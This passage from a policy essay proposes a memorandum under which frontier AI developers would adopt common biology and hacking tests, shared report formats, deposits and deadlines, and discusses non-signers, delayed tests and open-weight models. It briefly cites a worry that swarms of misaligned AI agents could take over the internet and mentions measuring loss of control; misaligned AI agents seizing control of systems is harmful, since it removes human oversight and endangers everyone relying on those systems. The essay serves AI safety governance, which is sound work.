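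Nine weeks is enough for the comparison only if the developers arrive with finished tests. Each could submit its existing biology questions and hacking tasks, and an institute such as UK AISI could run them all on publicly available models, which would avoid sharing secrets about unreleased ones. The developers would have to agree on the criteria before 4 January, as the GSM delegates did before the Paris trials, which leaves them less than a month.

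The report format is the easiest choice for March. Khan considers published disclosures the most ready-to-build part of OpenAI's proposal, because companies can adapt existing reports and the templates in Californian and European rules. There is not yet an agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI's progress in improving itself. Khan expects those methods and a supply of certified assessors to take several years. Until then, the signatories could report provisional results from simulated situations, but they shouldn't treat a good score as proof of safety.

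Agreeing on definitions can take just as long. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the meaning of a reportable "critical" incident was still not settled. The draft therefore leaves out incident reporting.

In June the chief executives would do what the ministers did at Bonn. They can overrule their own engineers, and a short public declaration that included the delivery date would make withdrawing before September embarrassing. The lawyers would need the summer. They should send the provisional format to the Justice Department soon after 8 March, so that any objection arrives before the signing.

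Developers can agree on general principles in much less than 38 weeks. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed ten principles for responsible AI in December 2026 after about two months of negotiation. A memorandum would take longer because the signatories would have to choose specific tests.

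### Why not allow four years

The operators allowed almost four years between signing and opening because suppliers had to design chips, build radio stations and write the software for telephone exchanges. The same interval after a signing in September 2027 would put the first common AI tests in July 2031.

That is too late for the dangers the tests are meant to find. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Twelve months from then is September 2027, the month of the signing. Even if the danger takes twice that long to arrive, it will come in September 2028, almost three years before July 2031.

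A delivery date much earlier than March 2028 would be hard to meet. A precise biology test needs about 1,000 questions, and specialists who wrote and checked 40 a week would need 25 weeks. The draft allows 26 weeks after signing. Anthropic's proposed law would also give developers six months to hire an independent evaluator. This suggests at least one leading company thinks it can arrange outside testing in that time.

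By Amodei's estimate, even March 2028 could be too late. But the developers could start using the provisional report format on 8 March 2027, more than six months before anyone signs.

### If a leading developer refuses to sign

If one of the three leading developers refuses on 27 September and the other four companies sign, the memorandum still takes effect. It would take effect even if Meta also stayed out. If a second leading developer refused, the memorandum would lapse and everyone would get their deposits back.

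The four signatories have to test from March 2028 whatever the absent developer does. They can't suspend the tests if a competitor behaves badly, though several existing safety frameworks allow this. A signatory that wants to leave has to keep testing for another six months. These terms are tolerable because the tests need not delay a release, and would be much harder to accept if the memorandum required a month's wait before release.

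The absent developer cannot hold up a disputed choice, because the working assumption stands without its agreement. Once the public can use the developer's models, the standards body can also test them, if the developer's terms of use allow this, and print the scores beside the others. Those scores would probably understate the danger, because outside testers could not switch off the safeguards, and the standards body would have to say so. The test questions change each March and September, so the absent developer's older scores would become less useful to customers.

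A developer that doesn't sign risks no deposit and can join at any time. Alcatel gave way in 1987 once it saw that everyone else would go ahead, but Alcatel would have had trouble selling wideband equipment to operators that had chosen narrowband. An AI developer could keep selling its models without signing, so it might stay out for years. It would face more pressure from governments asking for the common test results when they buy AI than from anything in the six clauses.

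### If the tests are late

Suppose that all five developers sign, but on 27 March 2028 the specialists have written only half of the biology questions. OpenAI's proposed law contains an example of a bad fallback for such a delay. Khan points out that under it, developers could release a model if the government tester missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when the tester was short of staff.

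Under the draft, the biology test chosen in March 2027 would apply instead. A developer would gain no time from the delay and could still lose its deposit for hiding a result. A company that joined in May 2028 would use the provisional test too. When the full version arrived, every signatory would have 30 days to repeat the test on its current models. A worse result might require action under the company's own safety framework. This copies the interim approval of GSM phones, except that the standards body could not withdraw a model.

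The provisional questions would be a year old by then, and the best models might answer nearly all of them. The standards body should report when that happens. It would still have to replace the questions in September 2028. If the full test was not ready when the provisional one expired on 25 September, the signatories would have no common biology test and would have to say so publicly. They should therefore make sure the testing contract allows another organisation to take over if the first is badly late.

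### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Any developer may join, but Chinese companies are unlikely to be among the first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the American and Chinese governments moving further apart on AI, and an American company might hesitate to share questions about biological weapons with a Chinese competitor.

The standards body could test many Chinese models even if their developers did not sign the memorandum, because the models are open-weight, or free to download. Testers could run them on their own computers, so the test questions would never reach the developer. They could also remove the safeguards to see what a model could do without them, which they cannot do with the public version of a closed model. But they could begin only after release, when it would be too late to stop anyone from downloading a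 dangerous model.

That is also why open-weight developers that sign would have to finish the tests before release, while others, which can still change a model after a bad result, would get 30 days. The extra week is a small burden, but it would benefit competitors that keep their models closed, and a court might ask who wrote the rule. Open-weight developers should therefore help write it. They may not get the chance under the current plan for the Standards Authority. 李 reports worries that they would struggle to take part in setting the standards.
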